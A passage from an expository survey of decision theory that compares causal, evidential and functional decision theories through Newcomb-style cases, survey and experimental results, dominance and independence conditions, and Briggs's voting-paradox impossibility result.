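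*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) requires a viable decision theory to agree with people's intuitions about realistic problems, but only those intuitions that survive a close look at the problem and at others like it. The paper approaches Newcomb's problem through easier cases, including one where a lesion affects which decision rule a person uses and another where the predictor makes the same prediction for every player. Someone who accepts CDT's advice in the easier cases but wants to one-box in Newcomb's problem itself has to say where CDT starts to go wrong. A defender of FDT could answer that CDT goes wrong at the last step, where the predictor first responds to the individual player.

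Two people who start from different convictions can use this method, each reach a consistent set of views, and still disagree. The paper's main support for using CDT in these problems is our intuitions about how causes work, but a committed one-boxer may trust those intuitions less than her verdict about the boxes.

### A button that only a psychopath would press

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case against causal decision theory (CDT) in which Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath in the world. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it.

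Under CDT, it seems that Paul should press the button. Suppose that leaving it alone is worth 0 to him, pressing it is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath, and pressing it is worth −90 if he is. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 given that he doesn't press and 0.95 given that he does. Before he has any inclination to press, his credence is therefore about 0.05. Pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, so under CDT it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and he should press. Under EDT it is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, and he shouldn't.

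Schwarz defends CDT by redescribing what happens to Paul. As Paul leans towards pressing, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent would not decide to press, but would become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath. With the numbers above, pressing and not pressing are equally good when Paul's credence that he is a psychopath reaches 0.1, which happens when his credence that he will press is about 5.6%.

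This makes CDT's answer much less alarming, because Paul ends up nearly certain that he won't press. But the two options are then tied, so CDT still doesn't imply that pressing would be a mistake, though Egan's intuition is that it would be. Schwarz also reports that Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, treats this reply as an alternative to CDT and argues that it fails.

Another defence questions where the intuition comes from. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* suggests that risk aversion may make the case less of a problem for CDT. A causal theorist can adopt a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion if she thinks it is rational, or dismiss the intuition along with other cautious ones if she thinks it is irrational. We could test this by replacing the button with a lottery that gives Paul a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90,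 whatever kind of person he is. A reader who would also turn down the lottery may just dislike small chances of death. But a reader who would accept the lottery and still not press the button is responding to what pressing reveals about Paul, and her intuition is a real problem for CDT.

Egan's cases may not pose a new problem, though. Ahmed (2010), himself a leading critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that they don't refute CDT if Newcomb's problem hasn't already done so. This is plausible because a two-boxer has already decided to ignore what her act reveals about things it can't affect, and Paul's reason for not pressing the button is evidence of that kind.

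Some philosophers respond to such cases by changing a theory. *Egan and Agents* starts from Egan's claim that there are counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, and repairs EDT. According to the paper, an agent's conditional credences can mislead her, as they do in Newcomb's problem. She should then replace them in EDT's formula with invented credences that are equal for every act. In Newcomb's problem, this makes the expected value of two-boxing $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. The repair gives the verdicts its author wants, but it depends on a separate test for when credences mislead, and a one-boxer will reject any test that counts the credences in Newcomb's problem as misleading.

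### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's case against FDT has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted "right", so the bomb is in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another predictor.

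Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but under FDT she should take the left box. If her decision function returns "left" when she reads the note, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and omitted the bomb. Let D be the number of dollars she would pay to avoid burning to death. Returning "left" costs her D ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, and returning "right" costs her almost exactly $100. FDT therefore favours the left box unless D is greater than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion).

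*Defending Functional Decision Theory* rejects the intuition by appealing to the average. It argues that for every agent who dies horribly, almost a trillion trillion save $100, so "Bomb is an argument for FDT, not against it". Demski similarly compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who took excellent odds and happened to lose. But the gambler bet before he knew the result, while the agent has read the note and can still take the other box. The averages support FDT's advice only if we already judge the agent's choice by how it would work out for agents who never see a bomb.

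MacAskill's description also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw two boxes and no bomb, she would have taken the left one for free. A real agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake, and the prediction didn't cover how she would respond to a bomb. Under FDT she can pay the $100 like everyone else. The case counts against FDT only if the simulated agent also read the note.

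Even with that gap filled, the intuition may partly reflect the horror of the bomb. Suppose the left box carries a fine of $1,000 instead, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Agents who would take the left box after reading the note pay the fine in 1% of cases, which costs them $10 on average. Agents who would take the right box pay $100 in 99% of cases, or $99 on average. FDT still advises taking the left box and paying an avoidable fine, but this no longer seems insane. The agent's position resembles that of Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays $1,000 when she is already safe. Anyone who thinks she should pay has accepted the kind of advice FDT gives about the bomb, and needs to explain why it becomes wrong when the stakes are higher.

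### A man whose father followed FDT

Averages don't clearly favour FDT in Schwarz's procreation case. A man whose father followed FDT must decide whether to have children, which would make him miserable. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60, and never existing at 0. Suppose he also thinks there is a 50% chance that he would never have been born if FDT had recommended against having children.

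Under CDT, he takes his existence as given, so he compares 100 with 60 and stays childless. Under FDT, he compares 0.5 × 100 = 50 with 60 and has children. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that followers of FDT then have a much worse life than followers of CDT.

Some defenders accept the verdict. A reader of *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* thinks a trivial calculation shows that "winning agents" have the children. In *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn takes a similar position, on one reading, about a stranger case in which a predictor creates only people who will cut off their own legs. Heighn thinks it is fine for a theory to recommend cutting if refusing would have prevented someone from existing.

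Another defence changes the case, so that the father follows whatever theory the son does. This matters because in Schwarz's version the father follows FDT either way, so a son who follows CDT gets the benefit of FDT without the cost. Imagine 100 families for each theory:

| | Sons born | Value per living son | Value per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's case, son follows FDT | 100 | 60 | 60 |
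| Schwarz's case, son follows CDT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Changed case, both follow FDT | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Changed case, both follow CDT | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In Schwarz's own case, CDT's followers do better however we count, which supports his remark that he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better. In the changed case, FDT's followers do better only if we count sons who were never born. A defender of FDT who appeals to averages therefore has to explain why a living man should care about an average that includes them.

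Schwarz doesn't think average success in a population is the right test. He would prefer to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

### How people answer Newcomb's problem

Nozick noticed at the start that the answer to Newcomb's problem seems perfectly clear to almost everyone, but that people split almost evenly on what it is, with many thinking the other half is "just being silly" (quoted in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*).

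PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers about the problem in 2009 and again in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 put one-boxing at 31.19%, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the figures down by group:

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% |
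| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Philosophers in departments like those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |

The apparent rise in support for both answers between the surveys comes mostly from how responses were counted. The 2009 percentages include people who gave some other answer, such as being unfamiliar with the problem, whereas the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. Among faculty who chose a side, about 60% favored taking both boxes in 2009, and about 61% did in comparable departments in 2020. Even this comparison is rough because, as PhilPapers explains, the 2009 survey gave people fewer ways to endorse a combination of views.

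Decision theorists favour two-boxing far more than other philosophers do. They may have been persuaded by good arguments that others haven't studied. They may also have learned the subject from two-boxers, or chosen to specialise in it because they already found causal reasoning natural. The survey results don't show which of these explanations are correct, and 48 people is a small group.

People without philosophical training used to look like one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three early sets of results. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their choices after an article on Newcomb's problem, and 74% of them took one box. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larson found that 17 of their 19 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky suspected that people were imagining a choice that could affect the past, so in 1992 they described the predictor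 as a computer program working from a database. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box.

The paper's two studies suggest the wording matters a great deal. Most people took one box in the first study, but most took two in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation. If some one-boxers thought their choice could change the prediction, their answers don't count against CDT, because CDT also recommends one-boxing when the choice causes the box to be full.

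The two-boxers in these studies don't clearly support CDT either. A causal theorist would take both boxes but would be delighted to learn that she had taken only one, since she would then probably be rich. The participants who took both boxes didn't make this distinction between what they would choose and what they would like to hear, which causal theorists consider crucial.

### Experiments with real money

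All these people were describing what they would do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, paid participants for their choices in small versions of the game. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted one-boxing. In fact no system predicted anything, and the participants heard nothing about its accuracy. In other conditions a random device filled the box. A third study used imagined situations such as a job interview, without the boxes, and included predictions by a human expert. The percentages show how many people gave up the sure reward:

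| Study | Participants | AI predictor | Human expert | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 41% | Not tested | 26% |
| Second | 601 | 42–45% | Not tested | 15% |
| Third | 303 | 27% | 37% | 11% |

In the last column, where a random device fills the box, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking the extra dollar, yet between 15% and 26% of participants left it. So some answers to Newcomb's problem probably also come from confusion or haste rather than from a view about rationality.

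Naito and Shirado interpret the increase under an AI predictor as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but the participants' beliefs only partly fit this interpretation. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above two-thirds, by Lewis's formula. Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some individuals' estimates may have been above the threshold, but a person with the average estimate should have taken both boxes even under EDT. In a fourth study, with 201 participants and five rounds, 31% of those for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing still took one box in the last round, although doing so had never paid them anything.

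So the experiments are informative about how people reason, but they offer little help in choosing a theory. Agreement would be better evidence if people had reached it independently and had understood the problem in the same way, but small changes in wording affect their answers, which suggests that many hadn't. If opposite answers seem obvious to different people who do understand the problem, then seeming obvious isn't a reliable sign of being right here.

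### Reasons to distrust the verdicts

Many of the cases are also unlike anything people have experienced. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays, Spencer allows that realistic versions of the problem might arise in monetary policy or elections but calls the familiar version fantastical. The bomb case is even harder to imagine as described. Nobody has ever had good reason to believe that a predictor fails only once in a trillion trillion attempts, and someone who read the note would be more likely to suspect a trick. Readers may be reacting to a more ordinary situation, in which a stranger who misjudges probabilities tells them to pick up a bomb.

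Yudkowsky and Soares object instead that it is hard to put much faith in intuitions that change with how a problem is framed. They note that some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that this may be because the money is vivid in the Newcomb story and death is vivid in the hitchhiker story, or because failing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. A philosopher who gives different answers could reply that the moral difference is real, since she cares about keeping her word. But then the hitchhiker gets something she values by paying, and the story no longer tests the theories.

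Clifton and DiGiovanni also make the deeper complaint that people who judge acts by their consequences shouldn't judge a theory by whether they like its advice. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge theories by utility, but they still give intuition a small role. They allow that sufficiently odd advice from FDT might be a reason to expect it to do badly in some fair problem that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, an intuition that something is wrong with a theory is worth attending to until someone has examined the theory directly.

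MacAskill can answer that his verdict is about consequences, because burning to death is much worse than losing $100. He and FDT's defenders disagree about whether to count the consequences of the act for this agent or those of the decision function for everyone it might have affected. Adding up utilities doesn't settle that, so anyone who prefers to count the decision function's consequences needs a further reason, and at some point that reason will be that it seems right.

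The same is true of the other standards. Greene, for example, considers it a problem for one of his imaginary experiments that it may imply one shouldn't smoke in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares look for problems that are "intuitively fair". They also use the method of cases, most simply in what they call the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her and that, after paying for the check-up, she would be $900 worse off. So under EDT she takes the $1.

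An evidentialist can point out that the problem comes from the agent's starting beliefs. If she had been almost certain that she would take the $100, the same reasoning would have led her to take it. But that hardly makes it reasonable to take the $1. This intuition is also harder to explain away than the one about the bomb, because the case involves no predictor or unborn sons, and people know how to choose between $1 and $100.

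## Formal conditions and impossibility results

Many decision theorists prefer to start from conditions that apply to every choice, rather than from an intuition about a single choice, such as the one about $1 and $100. One such condition is that a theory should never recommend an act that does worse than another in every state of the world. They then check which theories meet the conditions. People still have to decide which conditions to accept, and they can't accept all the attractive ones because some conflict with each other.

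### What a representation theorem proves

The most familiar conditions concern an agent's preferences. Her preferences are transitive, for example, if she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. A representation theorem shows that if her preferences meet a list of such conditions, there are credences and utilities for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, even if she never calculates it.

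Jeffrey's theorem for EDT builds on work by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent ranks propositions, including ones about her own acts, by how much she would like to learn that they are true. The most distinctive condition, averaging, requires that if two propositions can't both be true, the news that one or the other is true ranks between them. For example, if she thinks she is three times as likely to have won $100 as $10, the news that she has won one of these prizes is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = $77.50. The weights are conditional probabilities, as in EDT's formula.

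Joyce's theorem, from his 1999 book, also uses the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, and it covers her preferences under a supposition. It doesn't settle which kind of supposition to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the theorem yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how we interpret the probabilities in the formula. Brad Armendt had already proved a theorem for CDT in the 1980s.

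Having a representation theorem doesn't give either causal or evidential decision theory an advantage over the other. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer can both have transitive preferences that meet all the theorems' other conditions. The theorems show that each can be described as maximising some kind of expected utility, but not which kind an agent ought to maximise.

### Two kinds of dominance

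Dominance conditions do separate the theories. The causal and evidential versions differ in what they require of the states:

- Causal dominance: if the agent's act has no influence on which state obtains, and X is better than Y in every state, she should not choose Y.
- Evidential dominance: if her act is no evidence about which state obtains, and X is better than Y in every state, she should not choose Y.

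EDT meets the evidential condition because, when that condition applies, the weights on the states are the same for both acts. But EDT violates the causal condition in Newcomb's problem. CDT meets the causal condition and violates the evidential one, though examples of the violation are less well known.

Suppose a pill costs a dollar and treats a disease that has a severe and a mild form. Without the pill, 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild cases are fatal. With it, the figures are 50% and 10%. Patients can't tell which form they have, but those who take the pill all happen to have the severe form, and those who skip it all have the mild one. Half of each group dies. Taking the pill is therefore no evidence about whether a patient will live, and skipping it leaves her a dollar richer either way. She should skip it according to evidential dominance. She should take it according to CDT, because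 it lowers her risk of death by 40 percentage points whichever form she has. She should also take it according to FDT, since the disease doesn't depend on anyone's decision function.

This example makes evidential dominance look bad, but causal dominance has critics too, even among two-boxers. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* defends two-boxing but argues that the causal dominance principle is false. A game with a white box and a black box illustrates the difficulty. A predictor puts $100 in the box she expects the player not to choose. The player points to a box with either hand and gets $5 extra for using the right. The predictor is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand, but only half the time about people who use their left.

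Wherever the $100 is, pointing to either box with the right hand pays $5 more than pointing to the same box with the left. Causal dominance therefore rules out using the left hand. But people who use their left hand average $50, while people who use their right average $15 (0.1 × $100 + $5).

Spencer and Wells replace causal dominance with a principle about actual value, which is what an option would in fact achieve. A player of Newcomb's problem knows that two-boxing has the highest actual value. In the game with two hands, she knows only that one of the right-handed options has the highest actual value, but not which one, so the fact can't guide her choice.

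### An option known to be best

Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, use a similar principle to test EDT. They argue that if options have objective values, it should always be permissible to choose an option when one is certain that it has the highest objective value. They show that EDT violates this principle.

They don't think Newcomb's problem itself proves the point. An evidentialist could say, for instance, that the dollars in the usual table aren't the objective values of the options. The argument they accept is more general. Whatever objective value consists in, we can construct a case like Newcomb's in which it conflicts with EDT's advice. To get the idea, take a small version of the problem from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, in which the agent may take one of two boxes, and let the numbers stand for objective value:

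| | Predictor expected Less | Predictor expected More |
|---|---|---|
| Take Less | 100 | 0 |
| Take More | 110 | 10 |

The agent is certain that taking More is better than taking Less by 10. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, EDT gives Less a value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and More a value of 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. So EDT rules out the option she is certain is best.

Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to conclude. One is inclined to give up EDT, and the other to give up the claim that options have objective values. An evidentialist who gives up objective values can still say that an option is best relative to someone's information, but she has to deny that there is any further fact about which option is best.

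It is strange to deny this when someone else can see what is in the boxes. Gallow imagines the agent playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who has looked inside both. Oliver asks her to take More, as he would whatever he had seen. If she follows EDT, she takes Less. She would even give up $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from telling her what he saw, because if she knew, she would take More, which she now values at $20, instead of Less, which she values at $90. An evidentialist can reply that Oliver has different information and that she has to act on her own. But she knows what his information would lead her to do, and she is choosing only for his benefit.

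Followers of FDT also violate the principle when they leave a visible $1,000 in the transparent-box game. They could avoid the violation by defining an option's objective value as the value of what would follow if their decision function returned that option, but a causal theorist would reject this definition.

### Adding an option

CDT has more trouble with conditions that compare one decision with another. In an old joke credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a man is offered steak or chicken and asks for steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the man says, "Oh, in that case, I'll have the chicken." His choices break the independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Gallow states this condition, if X is not permissible in a choice between X and Y, it is still not permissible when Z is added.

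EDT meets this condition as long as adding an option doesn't change the agent's other conditional credences, because it gives each act a score of its own. To test CDT, Gallow describes a game called Utility Cycle. The agent must take one of three boxes, and their contents depend on which one a predictor expected her to take:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
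|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time, and the two possible mistakes have a 10% chance each.

Suppose the agent may take only A or B. If she takes A, it is worth $0 on average, while B would have been worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = $70. If she takes B, it is worth $0 on average, while A would have been worth −$70. So B is better by $70 whichever she takes. The principle that Gallow calls Minimal CDT therefore requires her to take B. Causal theorists of many kinds accept this principle, including some who reject the standard formula. By the same arithmetic, she must take C if her only options are B and C, and A if her only options are A and C.

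Now suppose all three boxes are available. If at least one is permissible, she may take a box that would be impermissible if the only alternative were the box that beats it, which violates the independence condition. Under EDT every box is worth $0, so she may take any of them, however many are on offer.

### Choosing in stages

Another condition, normal-form extensive-form equivalence, compares choosing all at once with choosing in stages. In Gallow's version, which is weaker than usual, if it is permissible not to choose X from X, Y and Z, then it is permissible to turn X down when it is offered first and the choice between Y and Z comes later. The condition applies only if the agent is certain that she will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. For example, if a diner may order steak from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, he may turn down the fish first and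 then choose between steak and chicken.

In Utility Cycle, what CDT requires also depends on the order in which the options are offered. Suppose the agent may take A now or choose between B and C later. She knows that she would choose C later, so her choice now is between A and C, and CDT requires her to take A. Suppose instead that she may take B now or choose between A and C later. She knows that she would choose A later, so CDT requires her to take B now.

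These requirements can't both fit a single choice among the three boxes. If B is permissible in that choice, she may pass up A, so by the staged-choice condition she may turn A down when it is offered first, which Minimal CDT forbids. If B is not permissible, she may pass up B, so she may turn B down when it is offered first, which Minimal CDT also forbids.

An agent who violates the condition can lose money. Suppose she tells an assistant to fetch box A, and the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60. She pays, because B is better than A by $70 whichever she ends up with. Asking for B at the start wouldn't have helped, because the assistant would have offered her C for $60 and she would have paid for that. The boxes are worth nothing on average, so she loses an average of $60 a round. Someone indifferent between the boxes would never pay and would break even on average. Lewis's reply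 about missing millions doesn't help, because both players face boxes with the same contents.

EDT meets the staged-choice condition in games like these. Eva, the EDT follower who paid to avoid looking at a light, isn't a counterexample, because she would have learned something between the stages by looking.

### When an added option is relevant

Gallow accepts Minimal CDT and looks for a better account of which alternatives are irrelevant. An extra option sometimes changes how the others compare. A guest at his boss's house might choose soda over beer to avoid looking like a drunkard. If she also offers whiskey, he might choose beer to avoid looking too strait-laced. The whiskey is relevant because it changes what his choice suggests about him.

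Gallow thinks box C is relevant to the choice between A and B for a different reason. B beats A when they are the only boxes. But A beats C and C beats B, so adding C creates a chain of comparisons that favours A over B. He proposes that a new option is relevant whenever it creates such a cycle with the old ones. The independence and staged-choice conditions then apply only when the added options create no new cycle.

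Gallow describes a theory that implies Minimal CDT and meets both of these revised conditions, which shows that Minimal CDT conflicts with neither. The theory compares options in pairs and combines the results into a ranking, ignoring a pairwise preference only if it is part of a cycle.

The revised conditions still rule out standard CDT. Suppose boxes F and F\* each hold $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take either of them, and box G holds $60 if the predictor expected G. The other boxes are empty, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. If only F and G are available and the agent starts out equally likely to take either, her credence that the predictor expected F is 0.5. F is then worth $25 and G $30, so under CDT she should take G. Adding F\*, an exact duplicate of F, raises her credence that the predictor expected F or F\* to 0.6. F is now worth $30 and G only $24, so she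 may take F. This failure is worse than the one with boxes A, B and C because the duplicate creates no cycle.

A critic could object that Gallow excuses CDT in just the cases where it violates the original conditions. He decides whether an option is relevant from the pairwise preferences a causal theorist already has, and an evidentialist doesn't share the cyclic ones. His proposal usefully shows that a causal theorist can have a consistent view of irrelevant alternatives, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt that view.

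It also does nothing about the lost $60, as Gallow admits. He compares the agent at different times to several people who ruin a shared pasture by each acting rationally. If causal theorists accept this excuse, they must let Eva use it too. Gallow therefore says that anyone who endorses Wells's argument against EDT must abandon Minimal CDT.

### Acts as candidates and future selves as voters

Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, argues that no formula can do everything we want from a decision theory. Briggs treats the agent's acts as candidates in an election and her possible future selves as the voters. In Utility Cycle, there are three voters: the self who has chosen A, the one who has chosen B and the one who has chosen C. They want the same things but have different credences about the prediction.

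The self who has chosen X gives each act Y the score

V*ₓ*(Y) = Σ P(K | X) × U(Y & K)

which is how good Y looks to someone who has just learned that she chose X. We can then write each decision theory as a way of counting votes:

- EDT gives X the score V*ₓ*(X), so each act is scored only by the self who chose it.
- CDT averages the scores that all the selves give X, weighting each self by the agent's credence that she will become that self.
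- Benchmark theory gives X the score V*ₓ*(X) minus a benchmark, which is the average score that the same self gives to all the acts.

Wedgwood proposes benchmark theory in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. In Tolkien's story, Gandalf tells Frodo that people can't choose the times they live in, only how to use them. Wedgwood takes this to mean that we should compare acts only within each state of the world and ignore how good the state is. The theory gives the verdicts Wedgwood wanted in both Newcomb's problem and Egan's psychopath button. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the average of the two acts in either state and one-boxing is $500 below it, so the agent should take both boxes. But the theory also weights the states by conditional credences, as EDT does. With the numbers used earlier for the psychopath button, pressing scores −42.5 and not pressing scores −2.5,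 so Paul should not press the button.

In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski restates two conditions that Briggs placed on such rules. The Pareto condition requires A to rank above B if every self scores A at least as high as B and some self scores it higher. Self-sovereignty requires the ranking of A against B to depend only on the votes of the self who chose A and the self who chose B.

EDT satisfies self-sovereignty but violates the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, where it ranks one-boxing higher even though the one-boxing self and the two-boxing self both score two-boxing $1,000 higher. CDT satisfies the Pareto condition, provided the agent gives every act some credence, but it violates self-sovereignty because every self's scores count in every comparison.

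Benchmark theory also meets self-sovereignty and breaks the Pareto condition. Podgorski shows this with a version of Death in Damascus in which Death's relatives are holding a reunion in Babylon. The predictions are nearly infallible, so the columns also give the votes of the three selves:

| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
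| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than another city and is usually much worse. But staying in Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark and going to Damascus about 366 short, while going to Babylon does not fall short at all. The theory therefore requires the traveller to go to Babylon. It also violates the independence condition, because it would forbid going to Babylon if Aleppo were the only alternative.

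### Why no ranking meets both conditions

We can use Gallow's three boxes to see why the Pareto condition and self-sovereignty conflict. The selves vote as follows:

| | Self who chose A | Self who chose B | Self who chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 0 | −70 | 70 |
| Score for B | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Score for C | −70 | 70 | 0 |

Suppose some rule ranks the three boxes and meets both conditions.

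1. The selves who chose A and B both score B above A. Only the self who chose C disagrees.
2. Change the game so that when the agent takes C, the predictor has usually expected A. The self who chose C now votes exactly like the self who chose A. All three score B above A, so by the Pareto condition B ranks above A in the changed game.
3. The change made no difference to the votes of the selves who chose A and B. By self-sovereignty, B must therefore rank above A in the original game too.
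4. We can repeat these steps for the other pairs, changing only the vote of the self who chose neither box. C must then rank above B, and A above C.

B is now above A, C is above B, and A is above C. No ranking can satisfy all three.

This result resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Letting voters say how strongly they prefer each candidate, which readers discussing Briggs's paper online suggested as a possible solution, solves many voting paradoxes but not this one. In the steps above, the whole vote of each relevant self stays the same, including the sizes of the numbers, so a rule that uses those sizes leads to the same contradiction.

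One reader also questioned whether future selves should have a vote at all, since a person who takes drugs may later approve of having done so. This objection doesn't apply to Briggs's cases, in which the choice changes what the agent believes but not what she wants. Another complaint was that the result can't be used to distinguish CDT from a theory that always picks the worst act. That is true, but Briggs was only trying to show that every theory breaks at least one condition that a fully adequate theory would meet, not to rank the theories.

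Podgorski proves a related result about independence for theories that rank acts by the selves' scores. If such a theory's ranking of X and Y depends only on the four scores that the selves who chose X and Y give to those two acts, then it can depend only on V*ₓ*(X) and V*ᵧ*(Y), the score each act gets from its own self. EDT is the only reasonable theory of this kind. So EDT does well on independence for the same reason that it one-boxes, which is that it never compares an act with the alternatives in the same state.

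| Condition | CDT | EDT | Benchmark theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dominance | Meets | Breaks | Breaks |
| Evidential dominance | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |
| Staged choice | Breaks | Meets | Breaks |
| Pareto | Meets | Breaks | Breaks |
| Self-sovereignty | Breaks | Meets | Meets |

The table uses the original versions of the independence and staged-choice conditions, and the simplest benchmark theory. Counting the entries would favor EDT, but the count doesn't settle which theory is best because the conditions may not matter equally. A committed two-boxer, for example, thinks causal dominance matters more than all the other conditions combined.

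### Giving something up

If no theory can meet a set of conditions, violating one of them isn't enough to refute a theory. Its defenders have to say which condition they would drop and why. Wedgwood drops the Pareto condition. He compares a decision to a debate, where the winners are "those who argue most persuasively on their own behalf", and he sees no reason why an act should need support from selves who chose something else. He also rejects independence, because someone with two options and someone with three are in different situations.

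To avoid recommending Babylon, Wedgwood removes dominated options before calculating the benchmarks. Podgorski objects that this looks ad hoc, since EDT would also recommend two-boxing if we first removed dominated options. He also reports Briggs's point that the fix fails if we change the case slightly. If dying in Babylon when Death expects the traveller there is worth −0.99999999999 instead of −1, Babylon is no longer dominated and becomes the only permissible option again.

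Podgorski's own theory compares acts in pairs instead of assigning each an overall score. One act beats another if it earns more relative to the other, by the measure that Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, settled on. One way to pick the permissible acts is to take the smallest group whose members all beat every act outside it. Aleppo then beats both other cities and is the only permissible choice. In Utility Cycle, each box beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three are permissible. This still breaks the original independence condition, since A is forbidden when B is the only alternative but permissible once C is added. But A only becomes permissible, whereas under benchmark theory a dominated option can become compulsory.

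Another response is to require good behaviour only in ordinary cases. Briggs uses the tickle defence to argue that all three theories do what we want in a wide range of situations. If the agent already knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice usually gives her no further evidence about the state of the world. P(K | X) is then the same for every act X, so all her future selves vote alike. EDT gives each act the same score as CDT, and benchmark theory subtracts the same amount from every score, so the three theories rank the acts the same way. This is reassuring for ordinary choices, such as a holiday or a pension, but it helps less with the arguments over Newcomb's problem, where the selves disagree because the predictor knows more about the agent than she does.

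We could also accept that some decisions are dilemmas in which no option is permissible. William Harper took this view of decisions similar to Utility Cycle. If no box is permissible when all three are available, adding a box never makes a forbidden one permissible, and the independence condition is not violated. A causal theorist could say the same about Skalse's boxes.

But the agent still has to choose. Suppose we add a fourth option to Utility Cycle, a box that always holds a bill for $1,000. If all four options are forbidden, a theory that only divides acts into permissible and forbidden gives her no reason to avoid the bill. The theory would also need to rank forbidden options, and if that ranking has to meet the Pareto condition and self-sovereignty, the same contradiction arises.

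## Whether the theories answer different questions

If every decision theory breaks some attractive condition, the reason may be that people want several things from a theory of choice. Some writers go further and suggest that CDT, EDT and FDT don't compete, because each correctly answers a different question. If so, much of the argument over Newcomb's problem is a misunderstanding.

### How the questions might differ

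The simplest way to distinguish the theories is by the question an agent asks when she follows each one, as *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* does. Under EDT she asks which act would leave her expecting to be richest, under CDT which act would cause her to be richest, and under FDT which act it would be best for her algorithm to output. The post also argues that FDT is wrong, which would make little sense if the theories only answered separate questions. Both sides may still seem right about Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing is the better news and two-boxing has the better effects.

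Another proposal is that the theories assess different things. CDT and EDT rank acts, while FDT, strictly speaking, ranks the outputs of algorithms. This is partly why MacAskill complained in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT "is not playing the same game" as the other two.

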